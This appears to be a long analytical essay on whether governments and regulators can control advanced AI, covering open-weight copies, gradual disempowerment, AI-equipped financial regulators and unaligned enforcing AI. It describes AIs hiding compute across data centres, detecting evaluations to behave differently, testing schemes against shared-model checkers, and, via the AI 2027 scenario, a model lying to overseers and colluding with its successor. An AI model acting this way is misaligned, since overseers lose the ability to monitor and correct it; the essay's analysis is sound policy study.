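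### Copies that nobody can recall

An order to withdraw a model works only while its developer controls every copy. The developer of an open-weight model can delete its own copy and take down the download page, but it can't delete the copies on other people's computers.

Open-weight models trail the best closed models by months. Suppose a company finds that its new closed model can break into hospital networks, and the Commission keeps it off the market. If open-weight models take nine months to catch up, the order gives hospitals nine useful months to repair their software, but after that anyone with enough hardware can run a model with the same ability. Thieves could eliminate the delay by stealing the closed model's weights. Winter and Bullock point out that a company gains little by delaying a dangerous model if a foreign power has already stolen the weights, and they want governments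 to write security standards for AI laboratories.

Regulators may also miss dangerous models if they identify them by training cost. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have applied only to models that cost more than $100m to train. A few months later, according to Winter and Bullock, the Chinese company DeepSeek apparently spent less than $6m on the final training run of the model underlying R1, which was among the best of its time. That figure understates DeepSeek's total spending because it excludes earlier experiments and the price of the chips, but the bill's threshold would still have missed the model.

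Copies of a finished model can also run in small data centres. Epoch says data centres below 100 megawatts are harder to find. A server with eight AI chips draws very roughly 10 kilowatts, so a 100-megawatt data centre could hold about 10,000 such servers. Inspectors would easily find the machines needed for Karnofsky's several hundred million AI workers, but a few copies on a rented server would look like any other customer's workload.

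A few copies of an unaligned AI can't own half the world, though. An AI that compounds its wealth, as in Christiano's example, would eventually need so much electricity that somebody would notice. It could delay detection by renting a little capacity in each of a thousand data centres that also serve honest customers. Satellite images of the buildings wouldn't reveal it there, so the state would need to compare records from different companies of who rents which machines.

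Some of those data centres would also be abroad. The World Bank describes computing power as highly tradable across borders, so a company in Lagos can rent a server in Virginia almost as easily as a local one. A government that bans a system at home may only move it to another country, where its police have no right to enter the data centre. Veitch cites Paul Nemitz, an adviser to the European Commission, who similarly complains that large companies cross borders easily, while the agencies that enforce the law are often small, underfunded and confined to their own territory.

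An AI company could try to move to a poor country whose government it can bribe. Today its engineers might refuse to go, but a company run mostly by AI would need very few of them. It would still need chips and a power station. Low-income countries had less than 0.1% of the world's capacity in data centres that rent out space, by the World Bank's count in June 2025, so the company would have to build almost everything from scratch. Other governments could see the construction and block the chip shipments.

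States would have far less influence over a rich country that refused to help. If the United States wanted to shut down a data centre in China, it could ask, impose sanctions or attack. Asking might fail, sanctions would be slow, and an attack could start a war between nuclear powers.

### A state that needs its citizens less

Even a state with every data centre inside its borders might stop using its power over them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how this could happen without an AI coup, or even a disobedient AI.

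Elections are one reason governments serve their people, but Kulveit and colleagues think that governments' need for people may matter more. A government needs people to earn the wages it taxes, staff its offices and serve in its army. This gives even a dictator some reason to educate people and avoid making them too angry. Police officers and soldiers can refuse an order, or stand aside while a crowd overthrows the person who gave it.

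AI could remove these reasons one at a time. If AI systems do most of the work, most tax revenue will come from AI companies' profits, and the government will have less to gain from schools and more to gain from data centres. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to states that depend on oil revenue. A ruler with oil money can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite without taxing ordinary people, who then have less influence over him.

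AI could also replace the officials who apply the law and the police who enforce it. An AI police force could watch far more people than a human one, and could predict protests and break them up before they grow. Legislation written by AI might become so complicated that people need another AI to understand it. People might still vote, but the politicians they elect might follow the advice of AI systems on what to do, how to write laws and what existing laws mean.

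Dependence on AI could weaken a state's levers even if no official wants it to. A finance ministry buys AI because it costs less than clerks, and an army buys it because the neighbouring army has it. Each purchase may be sensible, and every system may do exactly what its buyer asked, so aligning each system would not be enough to prevent the weakening.

The state in this account may be very good at enforcing its laws. An unlicensed street trader would be less likely to escape an AI police force than a human one. But people who wanted the state to act against AI companies would have lost much of their influence over it, while the companies would fund most of its budget.

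Kulveit and colleagues expect one kind of power to lead to others. As companies profit from replacing workers, they can spend more on lobbying for laws that let them replace more workers. The tobacco industry similarly used its money for decades to influence governments and public attitudes.

Obvious remedies can also increase dependence. If a government taxed AI profits and shared out the money, for example, people would live on payments from the state. That would give the state power over them when they had little power left over the state. A levy high enough to cancel a fast-growing AI's advantage would soon make the government itself depend on AI's gains for revenue.

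### What would it cost to switch AI off?

Kulveit and colleagues write that states would grow more reliant on AI and its profits. The claim that a state couldn't afford to switch AI off goes further, but simple arithmetic shows how a state might reach that point.

Suppose a country produces $4tn a year, and officials suspect that its AI systems will cause a $1tn disaster unless they switch the systems off for three months and repair them. If AI accounts for 0.2% of the country's output, the pause costs $2bn, so it is worthwhile if officials think the chance of disaster is above 0.2%. If AI accounts for half of output, officials have the same legal power and the same switch, but the pause costs $500bn, so it is worthwhile only if they think the disaster is more likely than not.

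American prosecutors made a similar calculation when they spared HSBC, but other banks could have taken its customers. If a government had to shut down the AI systems that ran its hospitals, food deliveries and tax office, it might have nothing to replace them with.

The example may exaggerate the problem in two ways. AI systems that produce half of a country's output could probably do much more than $1tn of damage. If the disaster would cost $50tn, a 1% chance of it justifies the $500bn pause. The government may also be able to switch off the suspect systems and leave the rest running. If ten suppliers each provide a tenth of the country's AI and only one of them is suspect, the pause costs $50bn, and a 5% chance of the $1tn disaster is enough to justify it. Pausing one supplier would not help if all ten had built their products on the same faulty model.

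A pause also causes less disruption if people can do the work themselves for a while. Texas had a small example in October 2026. Abbott had told the state's environmental agency to stop issuing permits to data centres, but campaigners noticed that some construction permits were still getting through. The agency suspended them, shut down its whole automated filing system and asked for applications on paper. It could do this because it still had staff who knew how to review a permit.

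Kulveit and colleagues give a reason to expect such skills to disappear. People don't spend years learning a job they expect AI to take over, and employers don't train them for it. So a country can lose the people who could replace AI before AI has taken the jobs. Veitch expects AI to become harder to withdraw as governments build it into their ordinary work. He also argues that legal categories can't apply to autonomous AI, because it has no legal personality and sanctions don't motivate it. That seems too strong while courts can still give orders to the companies that own it.

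### Militaries that depend on AI

Armies may find AI especially hard to give up, because doing so could lose them a war, whereas a hospital that goes back to paper becomes slower. Kulveit and colleagues expect competition between states to push them towards AI, since countries that rely on people for defence could fall behind those that don't.

Suppose two hostile countries both depend on AI for air defence, and engineers in both discover that the systems may contain a dangerous fault. Each government would willingly switch its system off if the other did too, but neither wants to be defenceless alone. They could agree to do it on the same day, but each would have to check that the other had kept its word, and both systems would stay on in the meantime.

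A state would also need its armed forces to deal with what Luban calls a very bad man, such as a data centre owner who ignored a court order and hired guards. If those forces depended on AI running in that data centre, raiding it would disable them. The generals would therefore advise against a raid even if the owner made no threats.

Evidence from 2026 indicates that the American government doesn't yet feel so dependent. Winter and Bullock describe a contract dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of War in which officials took or threatened aggressive steps, including shutting the company out of the defence supply chain and forcing it to change its model. Winter and Bullock think the government appears to have abused powers meant for foreign enemies and wartime emergencies. Whether or not that is right, officials don't usually treat a supplier this way if they believe they can't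 manage without it.

But an army that can manage without any one supplier may still depend on AI as a whole. Suppliers also have a commercial reason to make themselves hard to remove. Veitch quotes a Palantir executive who said in 2021 that the software company's mission was to become "the US government's central operating system". This was an ambition and doesn't show how far the company has got, but a government that relied on one company's software to that extent would find it very expensive to change supplier.

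### Would people let this happen?

Kulveit and colleagues explain why people might not notice and stop it by arguing that every part of society would be under pressure at the same time, so people couldn't rely on one part to protect the others.

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) accuses Kulveit and colleagues of technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and society has to follow. Their feedback loops all make the problem worse, and he sees none in which growing harm provokes growing resistance. The society they describe slides towards catastrophe without serious opposition, although new technology has often caused conflict in the past.

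Jedlička also thinks that people's beliefs about AI will matter as much as what it does. A healthy bank can fail if its customers believe it is about to and withdraw their money. Similarly, people who expect AI to take their jobs may organise against it before it has taken many. He calls such an upheaval a "social singularity", and thinks the expectation of very powerful AI could disrupt society even if the AI never arrived.

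Events in Texas give him some support. Democrats and Republicans there joined in opposing data centres, and a governor who had promoted the industry eventually paused approvals. In November he lost re-election to Gina Hinojosa, who had promised to keep approvals on hold until legislators passed new laws. Many other things could explain his defeat, but politicians in both parties plainly thought voters cared about the issue.

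However, Texans mostly objected to the use of water, the strain on the grid and pollution from gas-fired power stations. A company can deal with those complaints by building cleaner data centres, which would leave the state just as dependent on AI. The protesters also still had jobs, votes and a government that needed their taxes. Kulveit and colleagues worry about a later period, when people would have less to bargain with. Jedlička shows that the path they describe is not the only one, but he doesn't show that resistance would be strong enough or come early enough.

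The comparison with oil states also gives some reason for hope. Norway was a well-established democracy when it found large amounts of oil in 1969, and its government still answers to voters even though it no longer relies only on their taxes. A country with strong institutions might also stay democratic through an AI boom, although Norway still needed Norwegians to staff its ministries and its army.

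Kulveit and colleagues don't claim that gradual disempowerment is inevitable, but they say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing it. They suggest requiring human oversight of critical decisions, limiting what AI systems can own, and measuring AI's share of the economy so that people can see the change coming. They expect limits on AI to be mostly stopgaps, because companies will try harder to evade a rule the more it costs them, and countries that adopt strict rules may fall behind those that don't.

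### Building state capacity early

Winter and Bullock think governments should avoid heavy regulation of AI for now but spend almost any amount of money on being ready to regulate it later. They think that AI could transform society as much as the industrial revolution did, possibly within ten years, but that nobody can predict its dangers well enough to write detailed rules now. They also think a government needs years to build a competent regulator, so it should start before it knows exactly what the dangers will be.

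Most of their proposals would give officials more information. Developers would report to the government on their most advanced models, and they could not fire employees for warning officials about a danger. A US rule proposed under President Biden would have required reports from about five companies. Winter and Bullock estimate that each company would have had to send one email every few months. The government abandoned the rule after President Trump revoked the executive order behind it.

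Governments would also test models themselves and hire many more experts, though hiring is difficult when private companies can pay far more. The British government has given its AI Security Institute roughly ten times the funding of its American counterpart, and Winter and Bullock think even this is much too little. They suggest a reserve corps of experts from private companies, whom the US government could call on in an emergency.

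In-house expertise and stronger legal powers would help states with some of the weaknesses that the incidents of 2026 exposed. A government with its own experts and a legal right to reports would not have to wait for an email to a public inbox. A regulator that could update its own definitions could replace a $100m threshold after a $6m training run had made it obsolete.

Winter and Bullock leave broader emergency powers out of their plan because they fear a government could use them against its political enemies. But a government would need such powers to shut down a dangerous AI quickly. The plan would make officials much more likely to know about the danger, without making it much easier for them to act. In a country where officials could already cut off a data centre's electricity, better information might be all they lacked.

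Winter and Bullock also say little about dependence on AI, which could grow while governments prepare. In the earlier example, officials needed to see a 0.2% chance of disaster to justify a pause when AI accounted for 0.2% of output. If that share doubled every year, they would need to see a 6.4% chance after five years and 51% after eight. A regulator that took eight years to build might reliably detect a 10% chance of disaster and still advise the government to leave the AI running.

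A government could slow this process by limiting how much of its own work it gives to AI, or by keeping enough trained people to take over. Both would cost money every year and bring no visible benefit until an emergency. Winter and Bullock support their own, cheaper measures partly because those measures are politically realistic. In April 2026 they wrote that a moratorium on building data centres had no realistic chance of becoming law soon in America or Europe. Jacobs reports that New York had a statewide moratorium by August, though Winter and Bullock may have meant national laws.

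## Can police and regulators with AI of their own keep pace?

A government that kept AI out of its own offices would depend on it less, but its human investigators would have to catch offenders who use AI. Rohin Shah, an AI alignment researcher, argued in an online exchange with Cullen O'Keefe that if criminals have powerful AI systems, the state can give the police and the courts powerful AI systems too.

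### The case for AI-equipped police

O'Keefe worried that AI agents would hide their actions and motives better than people can. Shah answered that police with AI would also be better than today's police at examining actions, inferring motives and detecting bad behaviour. They would have a further advantage when the suspect is an AI, because legislators could give AI systems fewer rights than people and developers could make them more transparent.

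Suppose detectives suspect a company's human negotiator of paying a bribe. They can't read her memories or rerun the negotiation to see whether she would do it again. If the negotiator were an AI agent, they could read its logs and run a copy of it through a simulated negotiation 10,000 times with small changes.

Shah also pointed out that a chauffeur who refuses to break the speed limit may lose his job to one who will. Owners could likewise replace law-abiding AI agents with ones willing to break the law. The police would still have to deter those owners, but they wouldn't have to catch all of them.

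O'Keefe replied that police software would have to judge whether an agent's actions were legal. Engineers who could build that ability for the police could build it into the agents instead, which would avoid an arms race between agents that hide evidence and police who look for it.

Sheldon Mills, an executive director of Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), told the Financial Times that regulators would have to adopt AI to keep up with the changes it brings. "It is an arms race," he said, according to PYMNTS's *FCA Seeks More AI Regulation as Agents Take Over Finance* (2026). O'Keefe, by contrast, saw the race as a reason to look for another solution.

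The police don't necessarily lose an arms race. In the earlier example, a chemical company's AI agent made a violation that saved $10m profitable by halving the chance of a $60m penalty from 20% to 10%. Police AI that raised the chance back to 20% would restore deterrence, but the police might not need to raise it that far. If hiding the evidence cost the company $5m, it would keep only $5m of its savings, and a 10% chance of losing $60m would be enough to stop it.

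But hiding evidence may become cheaper. Human lawyers and accountants have to arrange each cover-up separately, whereas a developer who spent $5m on concealment software could recover the money by selling it to 1,000 companies for $5,000 each. Police forces could share their own software just as cheaply. The outcome would then depend largely on which side improved its tools faster.

### What have British regulators built?

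The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) wants to become an "agentic regulator", according to *Agentic AI* (2026), the law firm Greenberg Traurig's account of a speech by Jessica Rusu, the FCA's chief data, information and intelligence officer. One agent would supervise about 9,000 small firms that report transactions in wholesale markets. Other tools would help the FCA check that 60,000 legal and accounting firms follow anti-money-laundering rules, a job it takes over in 2028.

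When Rusu spoke in October 2026, the FCA was still developing the agent and building the tools, according to The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026). Four months earlier, in *Rethinking regulation for the age of AI*, its chief executive, Nikhil Rathi (2026), had said only that the FCA was "exploring" such an agent as a "first responder" to market abuse. He also mentioned a billion rows of data a day, but that figure describes the size of the FCA's data sets, not what the agent can do with them.

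*The Mills Review*, which the FCA published in July 2026, calls AI tools for detecting risks across the financial system "a necessity". The FCA is putting six of the review's seven recommendations into practice.

There is much less evidence of performance. In the speech *Working together against financial crime*, the FCA reported that tests in the payments sector had identified firms with possible money-laundering risks earlier than its previous methods, which relied on fixed rules. That is encouraging, but it doesn't show how much earlier the warnings came or how many of the firms were laundering money.

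The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces British competition law, already has a working tool, the Bid Rigging Intelligence Tool (BRIT), that scans the bids companies submit for public contracts. Suppose four builders secretly agree to take turns winning school repair contracts, with the other three bidding too high each time. No single contract would look odd, but the pattern might show up across fifty. Greenberg Traurig describe the tool but do not give the number of cartels caught. The CMA also has an "Internet Lab" that simulates a customer's path through a website and captures evidence, and it plans to develop AI agents that detect harm to consumers.

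### Models, money and staff

The firms that the FCA supervises are ahead of it in deploying AI agents. In a survey by the FCA and the Bank of England, 86% of 196 respondents used AI, according to The Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026). Of the 105 that answered the full survey, 80% had deployed agents, mostly to support human decisions. The results cover only the firms that took part, nearly all of which are presumably law-abiding. But a dishonest firm could buy the same agents today, while the FCA's are still in development.

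The police could do better against criminals who rely on open-weight models, which trail the best closed models by months. If developers gave investigators their newest models first, the police would usually have the stronger system. They would probably still be at a disadvantage against a developer's own agents. No police force could have bought the unreleased research model behind some of the agents in the Hugging Face attack, for example, so a government would need the legal power to demand access to such models.

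Better models won't remove the need for staff. The FCA already regulates the conduct of about 35,500 firms, and the 60,000 new ones will nearly triple the number it oversees, according to PYMNTS's *Watchdogs Build Their Own Agents to Keep Up*. Only 24% of the accountancy firms and 29% of the legal firms assessed in 2024–25 fully complied with the money-laundering rules, according to FTI Consulting research reported by PYMNTS.

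If those rates held for all 60,000 firms, at least 42,000 would have something to put right. Software might find them all in a week. But if each case then took an officer two weeks, and officers worked 45 weeks a year, the FCA would need almost 1,900 officers for a year to deal with them. Many of the faults may be small enough for an automatic letter, but officers will still have to handle the firms that ignore the letter or deny wrongdoing.

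Governments could afford more of those people, but they choose to keep enforcement budgets small, and AI doesn't change that choice. Rusu told a parliamentary committee that financial crime costs Britain roughly £15bn a year. The Serious Fraud Office, which prosecutes the largest cases, has £8.3m of extra funding for finding crime before anyone reports it. If that funding reduced the £15bn by even a thousandth, it would pay for itself almost twice over.

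### Is it easier to detect or to hide?

Suppose software checks a billion rows of data each day, and ten of them record a real offence. If it finds all ten and wrongly flags one in a million of the other rows, it raises about 1,000 false alarms a day, and 99% of its alarms are wrong.

A second AI system could then read the emails and trading history behind each alarm, which would be far too much work for a human team. If it dismissed 99% of the false alarms and kept all the real ones, investigators would get about 20 cases a day, half of them real. This is probably the best argument for AI-assisted enforcement, because regulators often have more data than they can read.

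Offenders can adapt to detection software. If a dishonest trader obtained a copy of a detector that catches 99% of schemes, his own AI could invent 1,000 schemes and test them in private. About ten would pass, and he would use one of those. The regulator can prevent this by keeping its detector secret. The trader could then test a scheme only by committing a real offence, and he would probably be caught the first time.

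Regulators have other advantages. The FCA sees data from many firms, while a dishonest firm sees mostly its own trades and can't easily tell whether its scheme stands out. Because records last, software in 2031 might easily detect a fraud that every detector missed in 2026. An offender therefore has to evade detection by future models as well as present ones, at least until the records disappear or it's too late to prosecute.

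On the other hand, a new kind of offence may not resemble anything in the regulator's records. A June 2026 FCA report on emerging technology, summarised in Mondaq's *AI In Financial Services* (2026), warned that current systems may miss new forms of market manipulation by groups of AI agents. Such agents might collude or push up a share price without anyone telling them to. Investigators of a human conspiracy usually look for someone who planned it and fears being caught, but in these cases there might be no such person.

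The simulated negotiation would also be less useful if the agent could tell it was a simulation. Kolt notes that today's agents often detect when someone is evaluating them and behave differently. He expects that superintelligent agents might avoid obvious violations and commit ones that people can't easily detect. Advanced AI systems could check other AI systems, as they have done in developers' safety tests for several years. Police could also study what an agent did in its ordinary work, when it had no reason to suspect a test.

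Detection should be easiest where the state already collects good records, as it does for share trades and public contracts. It will be harder elsewhere. A better detector would have caught the Medicare break-in, for example, only if somebody had been using it to monitor that website.

### Courts at human speed

Finding an offence is only the first step in a case. The FCA's 2026/27 work programme keeps people at the centre of regulatory decisions, according to Digital Watch's *FCA outlines AI-driven plan to modernise financial regulation*. A firm facing a fine also needs time to see the evidence, answer it and appeal.

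Suppose a fraud takes 100 days to detect and the court case takes another 600. AI that detects the fraud in a day would cut the total from 700 days to 601, or by 14%. Lawyers on both sides could use AI to prepare faster, but a rich defendant could also use it to produce more objections for the judge to read.

Faster detection can also just lengthen the backlog of court cases. A person the software flags faces no penalty until somebody proves the case. If AI found 1,000 solid cases a year and the courts had time for 50, only 5% would reach a judge, though regulators might settle many of the others.

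Regulators can act sooner by freezing accounts or halting trades while they investigate. The FCA already tries to step in before harm escalates, as Therese Chambers (2026), its joint head of enforcement, explained in *Beyond the headlines*. But if the FCA automatically froze every account the first detector flagged, it would freeze about 100 innocent accounts for every guilty one. If it waited for the second check, it would freeze one innocent account for every guilty one. People might accept that error rate for a one-day freeze if the state compensated innocent account holders, but they would be right to reject it for a prison sentence.

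Keeping the detector secret can also conflict with a fair trial. A defendant may want to know why the software flagged him, but explaining this could help later offenders avoid detection. The problem is smaller when the software only leads investigators to ordinary evidence, such as emails between four builders, because a court can judge the emails without knowing how they were found. The CMA uses its technology in roughly this way, to complement legal and economic analysis rather than replace it.

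Lawmaking is slower still. "Legislation will never keep up," Rathi said in June, citing "buy now, pay later" loans, which took about six years to come under the FCA's authority. The FCA did intervene before then. In October Rathi told MPs that his priority was to make full use of the FCA's existing powers, although Mills had said in July that it would need more.

### Hadfield's regulatory markets

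Regulators also know much less about the most advanced AI than the companies that build it. Hadfield thinks this gap is worse than with earlier technologies. A government can buy a car and crash-test it, but training a frontier model costs tens of millions of dollars, and its developer keeps most of the details secret. Officials who don't know how a model works can't write good technical rules for it.

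Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, therefore propose *regulatory markets*. The government would decide what results it wanted, such as self-driving cars having fewer accidents than human drivers. It would then license several private regulators, and every AI company would have to sign up with one of them. The regulator would work out the technical requirements, test the company's systems and charge for the service. The government would consider a company in good standing if its regulator did, and would penalize any company that didn't sign up with one.

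The private regulators would compete for customers, so they would have a reason to invent cheaper and less burdensome ways of getting the required results, including what Hadfield calls "AI to regulate AI". They could raise money from investors and wouldn't depend on politicians for their budgets. They could presumably match the salaries AI companies pay. A regulator could lose its licence, and therefore all its business, if its customers failed to meet the government's targets.

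Part of this already exists in the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that regulates American stockbrokers. It can fine them or expel them from the market, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency, has to approve its rules. But FINRA has no competitors, whereas Hadfield wants several regulators in each field, so that the government can close a bad one without leaving its customers unregulated.

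Companies might choose whichever private regulator was most lenient. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid credit-rating agencies to rate their mortgage securities, and the agencies gave top ratings to many that later collapsed. Hadfield replies that a lenient regulator risks losing everything, and that its competitors have a reason to report it. She adds that public regulators have their own temptations, such as the hope of a job in the industry. She claims only that private regulators would probably be no easier for industry to capture than public ones.

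Her reply is convincing if the government can see when a regulator has failed. Suppose leniency earns a regulator an extra $50m a year, and losing its licence would cost it $500m. It will stay honest if the government has more than a 10% chance each year of catching it. With self-driving cars the chance should be high, because officials can count the accidents.

The other result Hadfield suggests is that an AI model shouldn't make it easier for terrorists to develop a biological weapon. This is much harder to check, because the government can't wait for attacks to happen. It would have to judge whether the regulator's tests were any good, which would take much of the expertise it lacked in the first place. Hadfield accepts that the scheme depends on the government's ability to supervise the private regulators, but she expects this to be easier than supervising AI companies directly.

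Regulatory markets would bring more money and talent to the state's side of the arms race, at least in overseeing companies that want to trade legally. An agent without an owner wouldn't hire a regulator, so the police would have to deal with it themselves.

### What if enforcement worked too well?

Human officials can't notice every offence, so some offenders have always gone unpunished. Kolt warns that AI agents could enable what the legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain calls "perfect enforcement", in which the state discovers and penalises even the smallest violation.

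Perfect enforcement would make existing penalties much harsher. Suppose the fine for speeding is £100 and cameras catch one offence in a hundred. A driver who speeds 200 times a year pays £200 on average. If AI caught every offence, he would owe £20,000 under the same law. Legislators could fix this by cutting the fine to £1, which would deter him about as well as the old fine did. But they would have to make similar cuts for thousands of other offences, many of which they might never have wanted to enforce every time.

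Kolt worries mainly about unjust laws. He thinks perfect enforcement would make civil disobedience impossible, and that people who challenged a law might be punished before they could make their case in court. This seems partly right. Rosa Parks broke Alabama's segregation rules openly in 1955 and did not rely on being hard to catch. But the bus boycott that followed her arrest lasted more than a year. Prosecutors charged dozens of its leaders under an old law against boycotts, while tens of thousands of other people took part without being charged. An AI system that could identify and fine all of them in the first week might have ended the boycott long before the Supreme Court ruled against segregated buses.

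People also change laws by breaking them quietly. Many gay couples lived together when their countries still banned gay sex, and their neighbours could see that they did no harm. If the ban had been perfectly enforced, the couples would have been convicted and their neighbours would not have had the chance to see this.

A state could reduce the danger by deciding in advance what its software should ignore. The Mills Review makes a similar recommendation for finance, saying the FCA will need to set "supervisory tolerances" and "materiality thresholds" so that closer monitoring doesn't discourage reasonable risk-taking. Legislators could likewise allow AI-assisted enforcement for fraud and hacking but not for minor public-order offences.

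They could also limit the strictest monitoring to AI agents, which fits Shah's suggestion that AI systems could have fewer rights than people. Perfect enforcement against a trading agent doesn't threaten anyone's freedom to protest. But people may come to do almost everything through agents, including organising protests. Police who read every agent's logs would then learn about the private lives of everyone who used one.

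A government could remove any of these limits later, and the software would already be installed. Kolt points out that AI-assisted enforcement would give great power to whoever controls it. An authoritarian government could use it against its critics. A company that supplied the AI could design it to enforce some laws and overlook others to suit its business. If a police force rented its fraud detector from a company it was supposed to watch, it would need another way to detect fraud by that company.

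## What if the enforcing AI is itself unaligned?

If a police force's fraud detector had goals of its own, that would be a worse problem than a dishonest supplier. Shah accepts this. His case for giving the police AI assumed that engineers could already align AI systems, so he wasn't proposing enforcement as a way to solve the alignment problem. He told another participant in the exchange that enforcement wouldn't help much without alignment, because the police AI might not be aligned with the police.

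This is a serious concession, because the argument about competition concerns a world where unaligned systems outperform aligned ones. Police in that world could use an aligned AI that is weaker than the systems it polices, or an unaligned AI that is just as strong but can't be trusted. Enforcement was supposed to protect aligned AI from the alignment tax, but police who use aligned AI are at the same disadvantage.

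Governments may be able to afford aligned AI for enforcement even if it costs more than unaligned AI. A company whose AI costs 10% more than its rivals' may go out of business, but a police force doesn't have to compete for customers, so a government could pay ten times the market price for an aligned system. The objection that enforcers would have to rely on unaligned AI is strongest where no aligned AI can do the job at any price, for example because none can understand what the unaligned systems are doing.

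### A flaw that every checker shares

An enforcing AI can fail even without goals of its own if it shares a base model with the AI it polices. Kolt expects developers to build agents for different legal jobs on a few base models, because the leading models are notably better than the rest. An agent that drafts a law and an agent that judges cases under it might then have the same values and make the same mistakes, a danger Kolt calls a "legal monoculture". The same danger arises when one agent commits an offence and another looks for it. If their base model doesn't treat some way of disguising a payment as wrong, the second agent will approve what the first one did.

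Suppose three AI systems check every transaction, and each misses 10% of violations. If their mistakes are independent, all three miss the same violation only 0.1% of the time, so 100 violations in 100,000 escape. Now suppose each still misses 10%, but a shared flaw makes all three miss the same 5% of violations. Each misses about 5.3% of the rest, but all three almost never miss the same one. Just over 5,000 violations escape, nearly all because of the shared flaw. A fourth independent checker would have cut the original 100 escaped violations to 10, but a fourth checker with the same flaw would still let about 5,000 through.

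These figures also assume that offenders find the blind spot only by chance. An agent with the same base model as the checkers could ask a copy of itself whether each scheme looked suspicious, and use only the schemes that passed. The checkers might then miss nearly everything it did. The one advantage of a shared flaw is that once somebody discovers it, the same correction may work for every checker.

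### An interest in the verdict

An AI that helps write or enforce the rules for AI has a conflict of interest. Kolt's example is an agent that drafts lenient cryptocurrency regulations, or enforces the existing ones less strictly, so that it and other agents can trade online more easily. Almost any goal takes money and computing power, so an unaligned AI would have a reason to care about such rules.

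A human judge who owns shares in a company can pass a case involving that company to a colleague. But if the question is whether AI agents may own property, every AI with goals of its own might have a stake in the answer. People would have to decide such questions themselves and understand them without relying on an AI's advice.

Officials could test an enforcing AI for bias by giving it the same case file twice, with a person as the suspect in one copy and an AI agent in the other. This would catch a bias the AI wasn't trying to hide, but an AI that recognised the test could behave well until it was over.

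AI models already have some influence over their own rules. Kolt notes that Anthropic's "constitution" for its Claude models lists several of those models as authors, alongside five employees, and that the models often wrote the first draft. Anthropic invited them to contribute, so they didn't have to scheme for the role, and nothing suggests that they slanted the text in their own favour.

### Siding with the offender

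AI 2027, a fictional scenario by forecasters at the AI Futures Project, describes an enforcing AI that cooperates with the system it is supposed to watch. In one of its two endings, an American company called OpenBrain uses its older models to monitor its newest one, Agent-5. Consistent with the objection, these monitors are all either too weak or untrustworthy. Agents 2 and 3 are too outdated to be useful. Agent-4 is unaligned and colludes with Agent-5, having designed it to serve Agent-4's interests rather than the company's.

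The weaker models are still of some use. Before Agent-5 exists, they read most of Agent-4's research and flag some of its lies as suspicious. Agent-4 tells the humans that the work is too complicated for them, and OpenBrain ignores its own alignment team's memos. The company could have acted on those warnings without an enforcer as strong as Agent-4.

Later in the story, America and China agree to replace their AI systems with a common successor, Consensus-1, which is supposed to want both countries to flourish. The scenario explains how such a system could enforce a treaty between governments that don't trust each other. If one government broke the deal when the replacement was 30% complete, it would have to fight that 30% of its own infrastructure as well as all of its rival's. It could hide a few data centres, but its own new AI would search for them.

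This would work only if Consensus-1's goals matched the treaty. In this ending, the two countries' unaligned AIs design it as a compromise between their own goals. The inspectors can confirm that Consensus-1 is running on America's chips, but they can't tell what its goals are, and in 2030 it kills almost everyone.

In a 2026 scenario from the same project, Consensus-1 is more useful to humans. According to a reader's comment on *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control*, Consensus-1 limits one AI to 25% of the resources in space and another to 50%, and a robotic police force deals with anyone who takes more. Human institutions distribute the remaining quarter, but they depend on Consensus-1 to protect it.

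These stories make the danger easier to picture, but they aren't evidence that it will happen. In *AI 2027 Response*, Gatlen finds the deal between the American and Chinese AIs implausible, because one is much more powerful than the other and negotiating would be difficult. He also thinks Agent-4 might hesitate to build a successor that could turn out not to share its goals. If he is right, unaligned AIs might struggle to conspire, and the police could benefit from their rivalry.

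It would be risky to count on an unaligned enforcing AI not to side with the AIs it polices, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face readily helped one another. But those agents all came from one company and none was assigned to enforce anything, so their behaviour is weak evidence of whether an enforcing AI would side with another company's AI.

### Obeying a corrupt official

An aligned enforcing AI can also be dangerous, because it may serve a corrupt minister. Kolt thinks governments may eventually let AI agents decide which laws to enforce, how, and against whom. A minister who could instruct those agents would make those decisions himself.

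A minister could abuse enforcement software without inventing any charges. Suppose the software found breaches of the money-laundering rules at 42,000 British legal and accounting firms, and the minister told it to pursue only the 200 that had worked for the opposition. All 200 cases would be genuine, and a judge who heard them one at a time would see nothing wrong. To expose the abuse, somebody would have to compare them with the 41,800 cases the government never brought.

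Some human inspectors would refuse a minister's instructions or call a newspaper, but one of O'Keefe and colleagues' "AI henchmen" would do neither. The better aligned it was with the minister, the more reliably it would carry out his instructions.

The remedies for this kind of abuse are mostly familiar, though they all require courts that ministers don't control. Legislators could require the software to keep a record of its instructions that ministers can't delete, and give the courts access to the full list of suspected violations. They could also require the software to choose cases at random unless an official gives a written reason for choosing a particular one.

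### Do AI judges favour their relatives?

Researchers have begun to measure how AI models judge one another. Their experiments mostly test how models grade answers rather than how they judge crimes, and the models had nothing to gain from leniency. But the experiments can show whether models trained on similar data are lenient toward one another or make the same mistakes.

An AI judge may often prefer answers from its own model family simply because they are better. To account for this, *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a family's answers did better with a judge from that family than with judges from three other families. Across 9,312 judgments from open-weight models, all four families did better with their own judge, by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points. Familiarity may explain much of this, because judges could more easily predict text from their own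 family. Controlling for that reduced the estimated effect by 61%.

Other results are mixed. *Play Favorites* (2025) found that GPT and Claude judges gave their own families higher scores, but that Llama and Mistral judges did not. In *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a Qwen judge was 2.8 points harsher on its own family than the other judges were. *Reassessing Extractive QA Datasets at Scale* (2025) found little sign that models favoured their own answers to factual questions, and even less that they favoured answers from other models in their family.

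The bias can be larger when one model has learned from another. *Preference Leakage* (2025) measured how much AI judges favoured models trained on text from related models. The bias score averaged 2.8% when the text came from a different series in the judge's model family and 8.9% when it came from the same series. It reached 19.3% when training had passed the judge's preferences on to the model that wrote the text. A police force that trained its detector on the outputs of one company's models might therefore unknowingly make it lenient towards that company's agents.

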